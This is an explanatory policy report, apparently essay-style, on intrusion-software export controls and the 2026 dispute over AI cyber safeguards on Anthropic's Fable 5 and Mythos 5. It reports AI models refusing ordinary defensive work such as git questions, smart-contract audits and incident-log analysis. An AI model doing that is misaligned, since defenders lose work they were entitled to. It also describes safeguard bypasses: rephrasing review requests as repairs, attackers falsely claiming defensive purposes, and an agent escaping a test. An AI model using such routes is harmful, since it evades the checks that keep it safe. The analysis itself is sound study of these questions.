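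EFF had told its readers in May that they needed to fight the US proposal, but the joint filing it signed did not call for abandoning the controls. Anderson and the five groups wrote that their concerns about security research "do not negate the history of abuse" behind the rule. They wanted BIS to focus on surveillance products for governments and leave ordinary security work alone.

The groups also used the leaked emails to explain why a technical definition would struggle to distinguish legitimate transfers from harmful ones. In emails with Hacking Team, exploit brokers marketed flaws using information that differed little from what a researcher would include in a report of a serious vulnerability. The groups concluded that the difference between legitimate and harmful transfers was "primarily based on contractual arrangements and buyer".

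The groups therefore recommended an end-use control, a rule based on who will use an item and for what. BIS would restore the retail exemption and broadly permit defensive exports to non-government customers. The control on technology for developing intrusion software would apply only to government buyers and to military or police uses. The groups also wanted BIS to drop the special treatment of rootkits and zero-days.

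The groups suggested that BIS judge the remaining applications using evidence from outside the software, such as a product's advertising, the network it was intended for, and whether the company sold it only to police or intelligence agencies. After a sale, update requests from an unexpected country could suggest that the buyer had passed the product on. A vendor could misrepresent some of these facts, but would find it harder to hide the purpose of a product it had to advertise to surveillance agencies.

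A rule based on the buyer also has difficult cases. A control on all government buyers would restrict some defensive work, because governments run emergency response teams that receive vulnerability reports and help fix the flaws. In some countries, private telephone companies carry out surveillance for the state, so exempting all private buyers would leave some spyware uncontrolled. The groups therefore asked BIS to consider the use as well as the user, and to treat state-controlled companies as government buyers.

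They believed that BIS could make these changes without reopening the Wassenaar text. Google disagreed and wanted the members to change the text at their meeting that December. Anderson and the five groups asked BIS to publish a revised proposal with the missing definitions and exceptions, and to take a second round of comments before issuing a final rule.

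## How were the export rules revised, and what did the revisions achieve?

The United States never put its 2015 proposal into force. It asked the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to change the text first, and its own rules took effect only in 2022. The definition of intrusion software stayed the same, but the new rules depend much more on who receives an item and what they will do with it.

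### The decision to renegotiate

By January 2016, BIS had received more than 260 comments on its proposal, "virtually all of them negative", as a Commerce Department official told Congress. *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016) also reports that over a hundred members of Congress had asked the president's national security adviser to stop the proposal.

On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to companies and associations that had submitted comments, telling them that the United States had proposed removing Wassenaar's control on technology for developing intrusion software. This entry threatened researchers' ability to explain flaws privately. She also promised further discussions at home and at Wassenaar, according to an extract from the letter published by the Carnegie Endowment (2016). Any single member government could block a change,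 and the members eventually kept the entry but added exceptions.

### Old wording and new

The members made three changes over two years:

| What the entry covers | 2013 text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and software | For "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software (2016) |
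| Software | No exclusion for updates | Excludes software that only provides authorized updates (2017) |
| Technology | No exclusion for reporting flaws | Excludes vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response (2017) |

Other accounts date all three changes to December 2017. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, writes that American negotiators failed to win narrower language in 2016, and BIS also attributes the changes to the 2017 meeting. But the Wassenaar Arrangement's summary of its 2016 changes lists amended wording for both entries on systems and software. Its July 2017 slides, *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), already include the phrase "command and control". The members therefore narrowed the technical description first and added exclusions for particular activities a year later.

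"Command and control" describes an operator sending orders to spyware on someone's phone. The old wording also covered "communication with" intrusion software, which could include a malware sandbox that exchanges data with a captured program. The new wording is much less likely to cover an analyst's sandbox. But the members kept the word "generation", so the rules may still cover a program that automatically builds exploits.

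The exclusion for updates has two conditions. The update must run only with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, and the updated software must not itself be intrusion software or a tool for generating, controlling or delivering it. A hospital can therefore receive a tool that repairs its scheduling program even if the tool has to work around one of the computer's protections. The second condition prevents a spyware company from avoiding the control by calling its installer an updater.

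The members defined vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or communicating a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them. The purpose must be to resolve the flaw. They defined cyber incident response as giving such people the information they need to deal with an incident. A researcher's explanation of a flaw can therefore be exempt when she sends it to the vendor but controlled when she sends it to an exploit broker. Anderson and the five groups had argued for a similar distinction based on the buyer in 2015.

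These two exclusions cover technology, which mostly means information and technical assistance, but not the systems and software in the other entries. The members also added a note preserving governments' right to check that exporters are complying.

*Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), an article in the security publication Virus Bulletin, welcomed the result. Its author had worried that the old text would seriously hinder the disclosure of flaws and the sharing of tools that criminals use to run botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Hinck was more cautious because the broad definition might still cover legitimate security tools used for other purposes.

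Some officials thought ordinary reports had never needed a licence. In the July 2017 slides, a British official listed bug bounty reports as not controlled, five months before the members adopted the exclusion. Even so, a researcher deciding whether to email a foreign vendor is safer relying on the control list than on an official's slides.

### License Exception ACE

BIS published an interim rule in the Federal Register (2021) on 21 October 2021. It took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS issued a final version that May. The 2015 proposal would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The new rule keeps a licence requirement but adds a broad exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows most exports without a licence application.

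An exporter has to answer four questions:

1. Is the item controlled? ACE applies to "cybersecurity items", which include everything in the revised intrusion-software entries as well as systems for monitoring traffic across whole networks.
2. Where is it going? ACE is unavailable for embargoed destinations, which in August 2022 were Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022).
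3. Who will receive it? For dozens of other countries, including China, ACE excludes government recipients, private recipients or both, with some exceptions.
4. What does the exporter know about its use? ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator.

BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that these controls still do not cover published material or exploits. Military exploits may, however, come under separate arms rules.

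Most of the exceptions to the third question are for likely defenders. American companies' foreign subsidiaries, banks, insurers and civilian medical institutions can receive intrusion-related items even in countries where ACE excludes other private recipients. A Chinese hospital could therefore receive software for testing its own defences, but not a system for monitoring a national network. National incident response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan also qualify when handling an incident or a vulnerability report, although ACE generally excludes those governments.

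Commenters found the definition of a government recipient vague, so BIS made it more specific in the final rule. Telephone companies and internet providers now count if a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. This partly addresses the concern that Anderson and the five groups raised about telephone companies that carry out surveillance for the state. A fully private company can still count as a government recipient if it acts on a government's behalf.

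The test burdens defenders. One commenter warned that companies would have to check foreign researchers' government ties before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation with bug bounty hunters. BIS agreed in the Federal Register (2022) that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement. Without it, a government that ACE excludes could get the same tools through a contractor.

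The fourth question adds permission as a factor, which the definition of intrusion software leaves out. To answer it, though, the exporter has to judge a customer's plans from incomplete evidence. Commenters asked when an exporter would have "reason to know" of misuse, and BIS referred them to its existing advice on knowing one's customers.

BIS also found that an exporter could have avoided this question by adding certain encryption functions to an intrusion tool. Tools with those functions fall under separate rules, and the licence exception in those rules had no equivalent condition about misuse. BIS closed the gap by adding the same condition to the encryption rules. A product's maker can change its technical features fairly easily, so a rule that depends on those features needs some protection against redesign.

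### One flaw report, several recipients

Suppose a researcher in the United States finds a flaw in foreign-made hospital scheduling software. She writes an unpublished explanation of how to exploit it reliably and also has a program that builds such exploits. The table assumes that no sanctions apply, that the explanation counts as technology for developing intrusion software, and that the program has no encryption functions.

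| What she sends | Recipient | Does she need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | The vendor, a private German company | No, because this is vulnerability disclosure |
| The explanation | The vendor, a Chinese state-owned company | No, for the same reason |
| The explanation | A private exploit broker in Germany | Only if she has reason to know of unauthorized use |
| The explanation | A contractor collecting exploits for the Chinese government | Yes |
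| The exploit-building program | A private German security company | No, under ACE, unless she has reason to know of unauthorized use |
| The exploit-building program | A Chinese government laboratory | Yes |

The first two results don't depend on ACE. BIS explains that the disclosure exclusion removes the explanation from the controlled category for every type of recipient. The researcher could also attach a working exploit to her report without a licence. Under the 2015 proposal, she might have needed a licence just to send the explanation.

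The broker is the hardest recipient to judge. If it buys exploits for spyware makers, its customers probably plan to use them on people's phones without their consent. The researcher may then have reason to know about the misuse, even though her explanation has not changed.

The disclosure exclusion also doesn't cover information that isn't tied to a particular flaw or a planned fix, though researchers often exchange it. Some commenters wanted BIS to exclude this information too. BIS replied that much of what they described, such as attackers' tactics, was not subject to the control anyway. It promised more guidance but did not change the definition.

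### The European Union's test of intended use

The EU had included intrusion software on its export control list since 2015, according to Hinck. In 2021 it adopted Regulation 2021/821, which kept the list and added a rule for surveillance products not on it. The rule applies to "cyber-surveillance items", meaning dual-use products specially designed to covertly monitor people through data from information or telecommunications systems.

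An exporter needs authorization for an unlisted product if a national authority has told it that the buyer may intend to use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter learns of such an intention through its own checks, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorization.

The American exceptions use purpose to release items that the technical description would otherwise control, whereas the European rule uses it to control surveillance products that the technical list leaves out. The European rule can therefore cover new kinds of spyware that the list's drafters did not foresee. It is weaker when a buyer hides its plans, as a police force planning repression probably would in a purchase contract.

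Both systems still use technical descriptions. An American exporter must decide whether a tool generates, controls or delivers intrusion software before considering ACE, and the EU's extra rule applies only to products designed for surveillance. Technical features now mainly determine which exports deserve attention, while the recipient, the activity and the intended use do more to determine whether an exporter needs permission.

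### Evidence on the burden for defenders

The 2021 interim rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 proposal. This suggests that security companies found the revised controls much less threatening, although some may have lost interest after six years. Several commenters said the rule was too complicated.

BIS expected the rule to produce only 170 additional licence applications a year. For comparison, Google had warned in 2015 that it alone might need thousands of licences. BIS estimated the cost of the extra paperwork as follows:

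170 applications × 29.6 minutes ≈ 84 hours

84 hours × $30 = $2,520

These figures are rough. BIS took 120 of the applications from 2020 shipping data for existing export categories, which also include unrelated goods such as optical fibre. It estimated the other 50 from general data on technology exports. The calculation covers only the time spent submitting applications. A company may spend far longer working out whether it needs a licence, especially if it has to investigate a customer's links to a government. One commenter called the total a gross underestimate, but BIS noted that no one had offered data for a better estimate.

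Actual licence counts would be better evidence than a forecast, but they would still leave out most of the activity. Exporters using ACE submit no paperwork to BIS. US customs filings have a code for ACE shipments, but exporters don't have to file for software or technical information they send electronically. There would also be no record of a researcher who decided not to send a report because the rules were too confusing.

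The phone-hacking contest in Tokyo shows how hard it is to measure the effect of the revisions. HP withdrew in 2015 because of the licensing rules, and the contest returned to the city in October 2016, after Tokyo-based Trend Micro had taken over the programme from HP. Wassenaar's members did not adopt their first changes until that December, so the revisions can't explain the contest's return. Trend Micro was apparently able to run it under the old rules.

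### Evidence on the spyware trade

Governments have used export controls against spyware companies. In 2016, Italy revoked the general licence that had allowed Hacking Team to sell to many countries outside the EU, so the company had to seek permission for individual sales. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher with selling surveillance software to Turkey without the required licence.

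Both cases show that export controls can give officials power over a spyware company, but neither is evidence that the revisions improved enforcement. Italy acted before the members changed the text, and the German case concerned a contract from 2015.

The best-known American action targeted specific companies. In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its interim rule, the Commerce Department added the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send listed companies American goods, software or technology, and BIS normally refuses to grant one. Listing can hinder a foreign company whose own exports the United States doesn't license, but officials must first identify the company, and its owners may try to continue under another name.

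The trade is still large. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023), Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot counted at least 74 governments that had obtained spyware or digital forensics technology from companies between 2011 and 2023. Most had bought from companies based in or connected to Israel. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, although Hinck notes that Israeli law automatically adopts the group's controls.

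This count shows that export controls have not ended the trade, but not how large the trade would have been without them. It also covers years before and after the revisions. Figures on licence refusals would reveal little by themselves, since a company might avoid applying, move to another country or sell through an intermediary. The revisions removed a serious legal obstacle to reporting flaws, but no one has shown that they reduced abusive surveillance.

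### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The main recent effort has taken place outside the licensing system. France and the United Kingdom launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025, participating states agreed on a non-binding code of practice for how governments should regulate the market and use such tools themselves. The code addresses a weakness of export controls, because a licence to sell spyware to a friendly government does not prevent that government from misusing it.

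ACE has changed little. The text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, current to 6 August 2026, dates from May 2022. To revise the underlying controls, Wassenaar's members would still need consensus, which has been harder to reach since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Limits of the comparison with AI safeguards

An export licence governs a transfer before it takes place. The exporter usually knows the customer's name and the destination, often has a contract, and can ask questions first. An AI safeguard may have to assess millions of requests, each within seconds, often with little evidence about the user beyond the conversation. A provider could copy ACE's condition about unauthorized use into its policy, but it would have few of the facts needed to apply it to an anonymous user.

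Export law also gives exporters a strong reason to tell the truth. An exporter who relies on ACE and lies about what she knows could go to prison for deliberately breaking the American rules. Someone who falsely tells a chatbot that he is testing his employer's software may at most lose his account. A stated purpose is therefore weaker evidence in a chat than in an export transaction, unless the provider can verify it.

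The two systems also differ in how people can challenge mistakes. BIS gives reasons when it intends to refuse a licence, and the applicant can respond and later appeal. A user blocked by a classifier usually gets no individual explanation or appeal. But a refused licence may end a sale, while a blocked user loses less from a single mistake if she can rephrase the request or use another tool.

AI companies can correct a bad rule much faster than export regulators can. The first American controls based on the 2013 text took effect more than eight years after Wassenaar's members adopted it. Anthropic added its exception for source code about six weeks after releasing Fable 5, and a provider can adjust a classifier's threshold within days. But an AI company can also change its safeguards without telling anyone, so defenders may discover a mistake only when the model refuses to help them. BIS,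 by contrast, had to publish its proposal and chose to invite comments, which gave researchers a chance to object before it took effect.

The export dispute is strong evidence that a technical description can cover both defensive and offensive work, even when its drafters want to protect researchers. It is much weaker evidence about how well a test of purpose would work for AI, because the officials who added such tests to the export rules could rely on exporters to identify their customers.

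## What have security researchers objected to in AI cyber safeguards?

In June 2026, the United States applied export controls to two AI models after researchers found a way past the cyber safeguards on one of them. Many security researchers objected to the order, as others had to the 2015 intrusion-software proposal. They also objected to the safeguards, which blocked some ordinary defensive work before the order and more afterwards.

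### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and that Friday the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

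Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that the order would have kept even Anthropic's noncitizen employees from working on the models. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Most public information about the government's reasons comes from news reports. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials concluded that if American researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* also mentions worries about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5,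 in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The reported reasoning is plausible but incomplete. A safeguard that researchers bypass within days probably won't stop a determined foreign intelligence service. But the danger depends on what the model provides once someone bypasses it, and the government published no assessment of that.

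Senator Mark Warner accepts that restrictions on AI exports may sometimes be warranted, but he told CyberScoop that they need a transparent process with clear rules. He questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic.

### An end-use rule without an end use

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter's first legal ground was a rule on military-intelligence uses by parties from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Its second was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

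The first of these is an end-use control, the type of rule that Anderson and the five groups recommended in 2015. But the letter didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and it covered foreign nationals from every country. A Canadian technician securing a hospital's network lost access just as a Russian intelligence officer did. The order therefore lacked the main advantage of an end-use control, which is sparing harmless users.

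The essay also argues that answering a foreigner's question may not count as an export. Inside the United States, the relevant rule applies when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. Users of Fable 5 see its answers but not its weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

To support this argument, the essay points out that the export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, the compiled form, even though people can reverse engineer it. American export law is stricter about source code because source code reveals how the technology works. Anthropic's rule also distinguishes between the two forms but is stricter about binaries, so neither form is more sensitive in general.

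A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument about what counts as a release. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### Repairing code reveals its flaws

In the Amazon tests, a request to repair code produced security findings that a request to review the same code had not. This shows why it is hard to restrict work on source code, since repairing a flaw gives someone the same knowledge as finding it.

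If a model adds the missing length check to the last-name program, anyone who compares the two versions can see what was wrong. The programmer then needs to test the repair, for example by entering a name that is too long and checking that the old version crashes and the new one doesn't. The same test demonstrates the flaw on any unrepaired copy. A provider therefore can't fully help with repairs while keeping users from learning about the flaws.

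Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, by then head of the security company Luta Security, to assess the Amazon report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had done what defenders most need by finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix. She thought that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairs. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed her post, added that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. A practitioner quoted by SecurityWeek called writing code and finding flaws "two sides of the same capability".

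Moussouris's account needs some caution because readers couldn't check it against the report, which she believed no other outside expert had read. She described scripts that test patches, whereas Anthropic acknowledged that the model had once demonstrated an exploit. Both may be describing the same output, since testing a patch often requires triggering the flaw. But a demonstration can also go further than a patch requires, and outsiders can't tell how far this one went.

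Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. Many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from an earlier generation.

This is good evidence that the reported findings gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers had used flaws that were publicly known or that they had planted themselves. The comparison therefore can't show whether the technique would have worked on a flaw that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic also had a strong interest in the result, although other people could repeat most of the comparison with widely available models.

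### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media gives the letter's title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" and dates it Sunday, 14 June. According to Kahn, about 100 security professionals, including people from Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google, had signed by Monday. Axios soon counted nearly 150.

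The signers wanted the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders already did similar work with other models, including Chinese ones. The order didn't apply to OpenAI's comparable tools. Stamos also worried that if the government punished a company because its model could identify vulnerabilities, other American developers might remove abilities that defenders depend on.

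Two of the letter's claims are in tension, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little when one model disappears. The signers could reply that the findings in the Amazon report were ordinary but the models' full abilities were not. Anthropic's tests partly support this reply, since Mythos 5 completed more exploits than the company's other models. But such abilities would also give the government more reason to worry about who can use Mythos.

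Moussouris acknowledged that the letter's other signers hadn't read the report. The letter is therefore strong evidence of what experienced defenders feared from the order, but it adds little independent evidence about what Amazon found.

### The new classifier

To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The company says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". It also admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks".

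Moussouris had predicted that any fix would only weaken the model for defence. Anthropic did block this particular technique, so she was wrong if she meant that it couldn't. She was right that blocking it would burden legitimate users, but Anthropic didn't publish how many more harmless requests the new classifier stops, so outsiders can't tell how much.

The new classifier's security benefit is also uncertain. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, though its own safeguards may sometimes prevent that. Anthropic had just shown that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. For flaws as easy to find as those in the report, the new classifier probably inconvenienced programmers more than it hindered attackers.

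In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She expected that most organizations needing help would not qualify for Mythos and would have to make do with the restricted model. She also thought other American companies would feel pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar orders. She wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and waste computing power.

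### Anthropic's defence of the safety margin

Anthropic responds to such complaints by saying that it blocks some harmless requests on purpose. It gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available, and it knew this would frustrate users. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for the company's research, told Fortune (2026) at the launch that the safeguards would block some benign requests at first and that her team was working to improve them.

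A wide margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the classifier's score for every request by 0.2:

| Request | Normal score | Score with the jailbreak | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.6 | 0.4 | Gets through | Still blocked |
| Probably harmless | 0.3 | 0.1 | Allowed even without the jailbreak | Gets through |

With the lower threshold, the jailbreak gets the user only an answer that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic believes the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June, including Amazon's, were minor in this way.

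This defence is reasonable if the alternative was not releasing the model. An accountant or a biologist gets a better model, and a security engineer can still use an older one for blocked requests. But defenders bear most of the drawbacks, while people in other fields get most of the benefits. Anthropic alone also decides how wide the safety margin is, so defenders can't check whether a narrower one would have been safe enough.

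Another drawback of blocking harmless work is that anyone who gets the model to do it has technically bypassed a safeguard. In June, the government treated such a bypass as a national security problem. If Anthropic had then allowed everyone to use the model to look for flaws in source code, as it did six weeks later with Opus 5, most of the Amazon findings would have been permitted answers. Only the exploit demonstration might still have broken the rules.

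Anthropic concluded instead that companies and governments need a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can learn it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, judging by Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. Such a scale might have given officials a reason to wait, but a government that distrusts a company may also distrust its scores.

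### Defenders who met refusals

Complaints about the safeguards began before Fable 5. In April 2026, the security practitioner Graham Helton asked Anthropic's coding tool about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Helton (2026) recounts in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that the tool refused and directed him to the Cyber Verification Program, which approved him a few days after he registered.

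When Fable 5 came out, auditors of smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, found that it wouldn't help them look for vulnerabilities. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that the safeguards redirected such requests to Opus 4.8. The open letter called the launch-day safeguards a "source of humor" among security workers.

The best-documented case is from July, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The responders wanted a model's help in analyzing a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploits. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their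 own machines. With it, they did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). The attacking agent turned out to be running on OpenAI models. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, writes that the agent had escaped from a test for which OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards.

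Submitting logs didn't help the responders, even though Anthropic's July categories list log analysis as benign. The log of an attack contains the attacker's commands, and a classifier may respond to those commands in much the same way whether a user wants to understand them or run them.

### The turn to open-weight models

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". He recommends open models, which defenders can use without anyone's permission. He has a commercial reason to recommend them, because his company's business depends on open models. But the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, also advises teams to test a capable open-weight model before they need one.

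Cisco Talos calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". It argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model with fewer restrictions. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a model under their own control as a backup. It gives no refusal rates of its own.

Other research by Talos complicates this argument. Talos studied chat logs and coding sessions that criminals had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the criminals mostly used closed models, including Claude, and easily got around the safeguards. Another attacker met only ten policy refusals in more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Criminals who leave their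 logs exposed are probably less careful than most. Even so, these cases give developers a reason to have safeguards on closed models, though critics can also cite them to question whether the existing safeguards are worth their drawbacks.

The cases also help explain why developers hesitate to relax safeguards. The security news site teiss notes that attackers in recent breaches got help from models by claiming to do legitimate defensive work. A provider that accepted every incident responder's explanation would also accept these attackers' claims.

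Some critics want better ways to verify defenders. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports the view of Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, that no leading provider offers legitimate incident responders a verified way past the safeguards. This is too strong, since both Anthropic and OpenAI verify defenders and then loosen some restrictions. But advance approval does little for a team that hasn't applied before an attack. Helton waited a few days for approval, while the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

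Anthropic has tried to reach more defenders by expanding its verification programme and putting Mythos 5 into products they already use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also offers $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These measures help established security teams and projects more than they help an engineer who unexpectedly has to examine one old program.

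### Bad rules and mistaken blocks

Practitioners often describe all refusals as oversensitive safeguards, but the causes differ, and so do the remedies:

| Blocked work | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A penetration test that the client has authorized | The rule | Verified access or a different rule |
| A search for flaws in a licensed program's binary | The rule | Verified access or a different rule |
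| Routine debugging on Fable 5 | The safety margin | A narrower margin or a more accurate classifier |
| Analysis of an attack log | The safety margin or a mistake | A more accurate classifier |
| A question about git settings | Probably a mistake | A more accurate classifier |

A perfect classifier would still block the first two, because Anthropic intends to block them. The policy is meant to allow debugging and log analysis, so complaints about those may show that Anthropic can't yet apply the policy accurately enough, but they don't show that the policy itself is wrong.

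With Opus 5 in July, Anthropic changed its rule to let everyone search source code for flaws. It also expected the model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, SecurityWeek reported. Smart-contract auditors who have the source code can now get help that Fable 5 had refused them.

The exception addresses the strongest objection from June, but only for source code. Moussouris's argument is harder to apply to binaries because a person who finds a flaw in one often has to rely on the vendor to fix it. The argument still holds for someone who can patch a binary directly, as the machines in DARPA's 2016 contest did.

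Few people seem to have criticized the binary rule directly since July. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, writes that Opus 5 declines to analyze binary files to find memory flaws, but its main complaint is that defenders can find a flaw in source code and can't get a working exploit to confirm it. That is an objection to the ban on exploits, which also applies to source code.

The apparent lack of criticism doesn't show that the rule is harmless. Far fewer people analyze binaries than write source code, and many of those who do may have verified access or already use other tools. An engineer who switches to an open-weight model after one refusal may never complain in public.

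## How well does the source-binary line work in practice?

Anthropic reports that, in its tests, its classifiers mostly block searches of binaries and allow searches of source code. It has also published several figures on how often its safeguards intervene. But neither the tests nor the figures show how many attackers the rule stops. That depends on who sends the blocked requests and what they do next, and nobody seems to have published data on either.

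### The tests for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1

To test vulnerability finding on Opus 5, Anthropic sampled real conversations from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade them using a method meant to protect users' privacy. It separated searches of source code from searches of binaries and measured how many of each the safeguards blocked.

For defensive coding, Anthropic drew on a broader mix of security conversations with two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A language model judged whether each session was purely defensive, for example because the user was patching a known flaw or responding to an incident. For harmful requests, Anthropic compiled examples of the work it intends to block for general users, such as building malware or exploits.

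Anthropic repeated all these tests for Fable 5.1. It plots the block rates in charts and describes the changes in words:

| Kind of request | Opus 5 compared with Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching source code for flaws | Far fewer blocked | Fewer blocked than on Fable 5, and about as many as on Opus 5 |
| Searching binaries for flaws | Slightly fewer blocked | Little different from Opus 5 |
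| Defensive coding | Far fewer blocked | Far fewer blocked than on Fable 5, but more than on Opus 5 |
| Harmful requests | Nearly as many blocked | All or nearly all blocked |

These results suggest that the classifiers can tell source code from binaries in ordinary conversations, since Anthropic loosened its safeguards for source code but barely loosened them for binaries. There is no separate group for decompiled code or firmware, though, so the results provide little evidence about the forms that are hardest to classify.

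The true block rate for binary searches could also be lower than the measured one, because the sample would not include searches that the monitoring probes missed. The safeguards that block requests begin with a probe too, and it might well miss the same searches.

Anthropic also tested how well the Opus 5 safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 100 hours trying and completed one of the harmful tasks it was set. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none. But the kinds of task Anthropic lists for its own automated attacker, such as ransomware and large-scale data theft, don't include searching a binary for flaws. The tests are therefore evidence that the safeguards resist serious misuse, but much weaker evidence of how well they enforce the line between source code and binaries.

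### Labels that come from the input

The vulnerability tests have a more basic limitation, because Anthropic sorted the searches by input rather than purpose. In a chart caption for Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls the binary set "violative", meaning the requests break its policy. Blocking a request therefore counts as a success whenever the input is a binary, no matter who sent it.

The results show that the classifier follows the source-binary line, but they can't show that this line matches users' intent. If the classifier had blocked 95 of 100 searches of binaries, the test would have reported a 95% block rate whether the searches had all come from hospital technicians checking software they had licensed or all from ransomware gangs.

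This is a reasonable way to check a classifier, because a developer needs to know whether its safeguards work as designed. However, the block rate does not show that the rule stops attackers.

The defensive-coding test was different because the grader judged the purpose of each session. Anthropic could have a grader do the same for the binary searches. A grader that sees only the conversation would make mistakes, but it would be judging the user's purpose. Anthropic has measured mistaken blocks for defensive coding but not for binary searches, where its own rule makes them most likely.

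The test on harmful requests measures recall, the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag. A classifier that blocked every conversation would have perfect recall, so the figure is informative only alongside the results for defensive coding. Fable 5.1 did so well on the harmful-request test that Anthropic can no longer use the test to detect further improvement.

### How often the safeguards intervene

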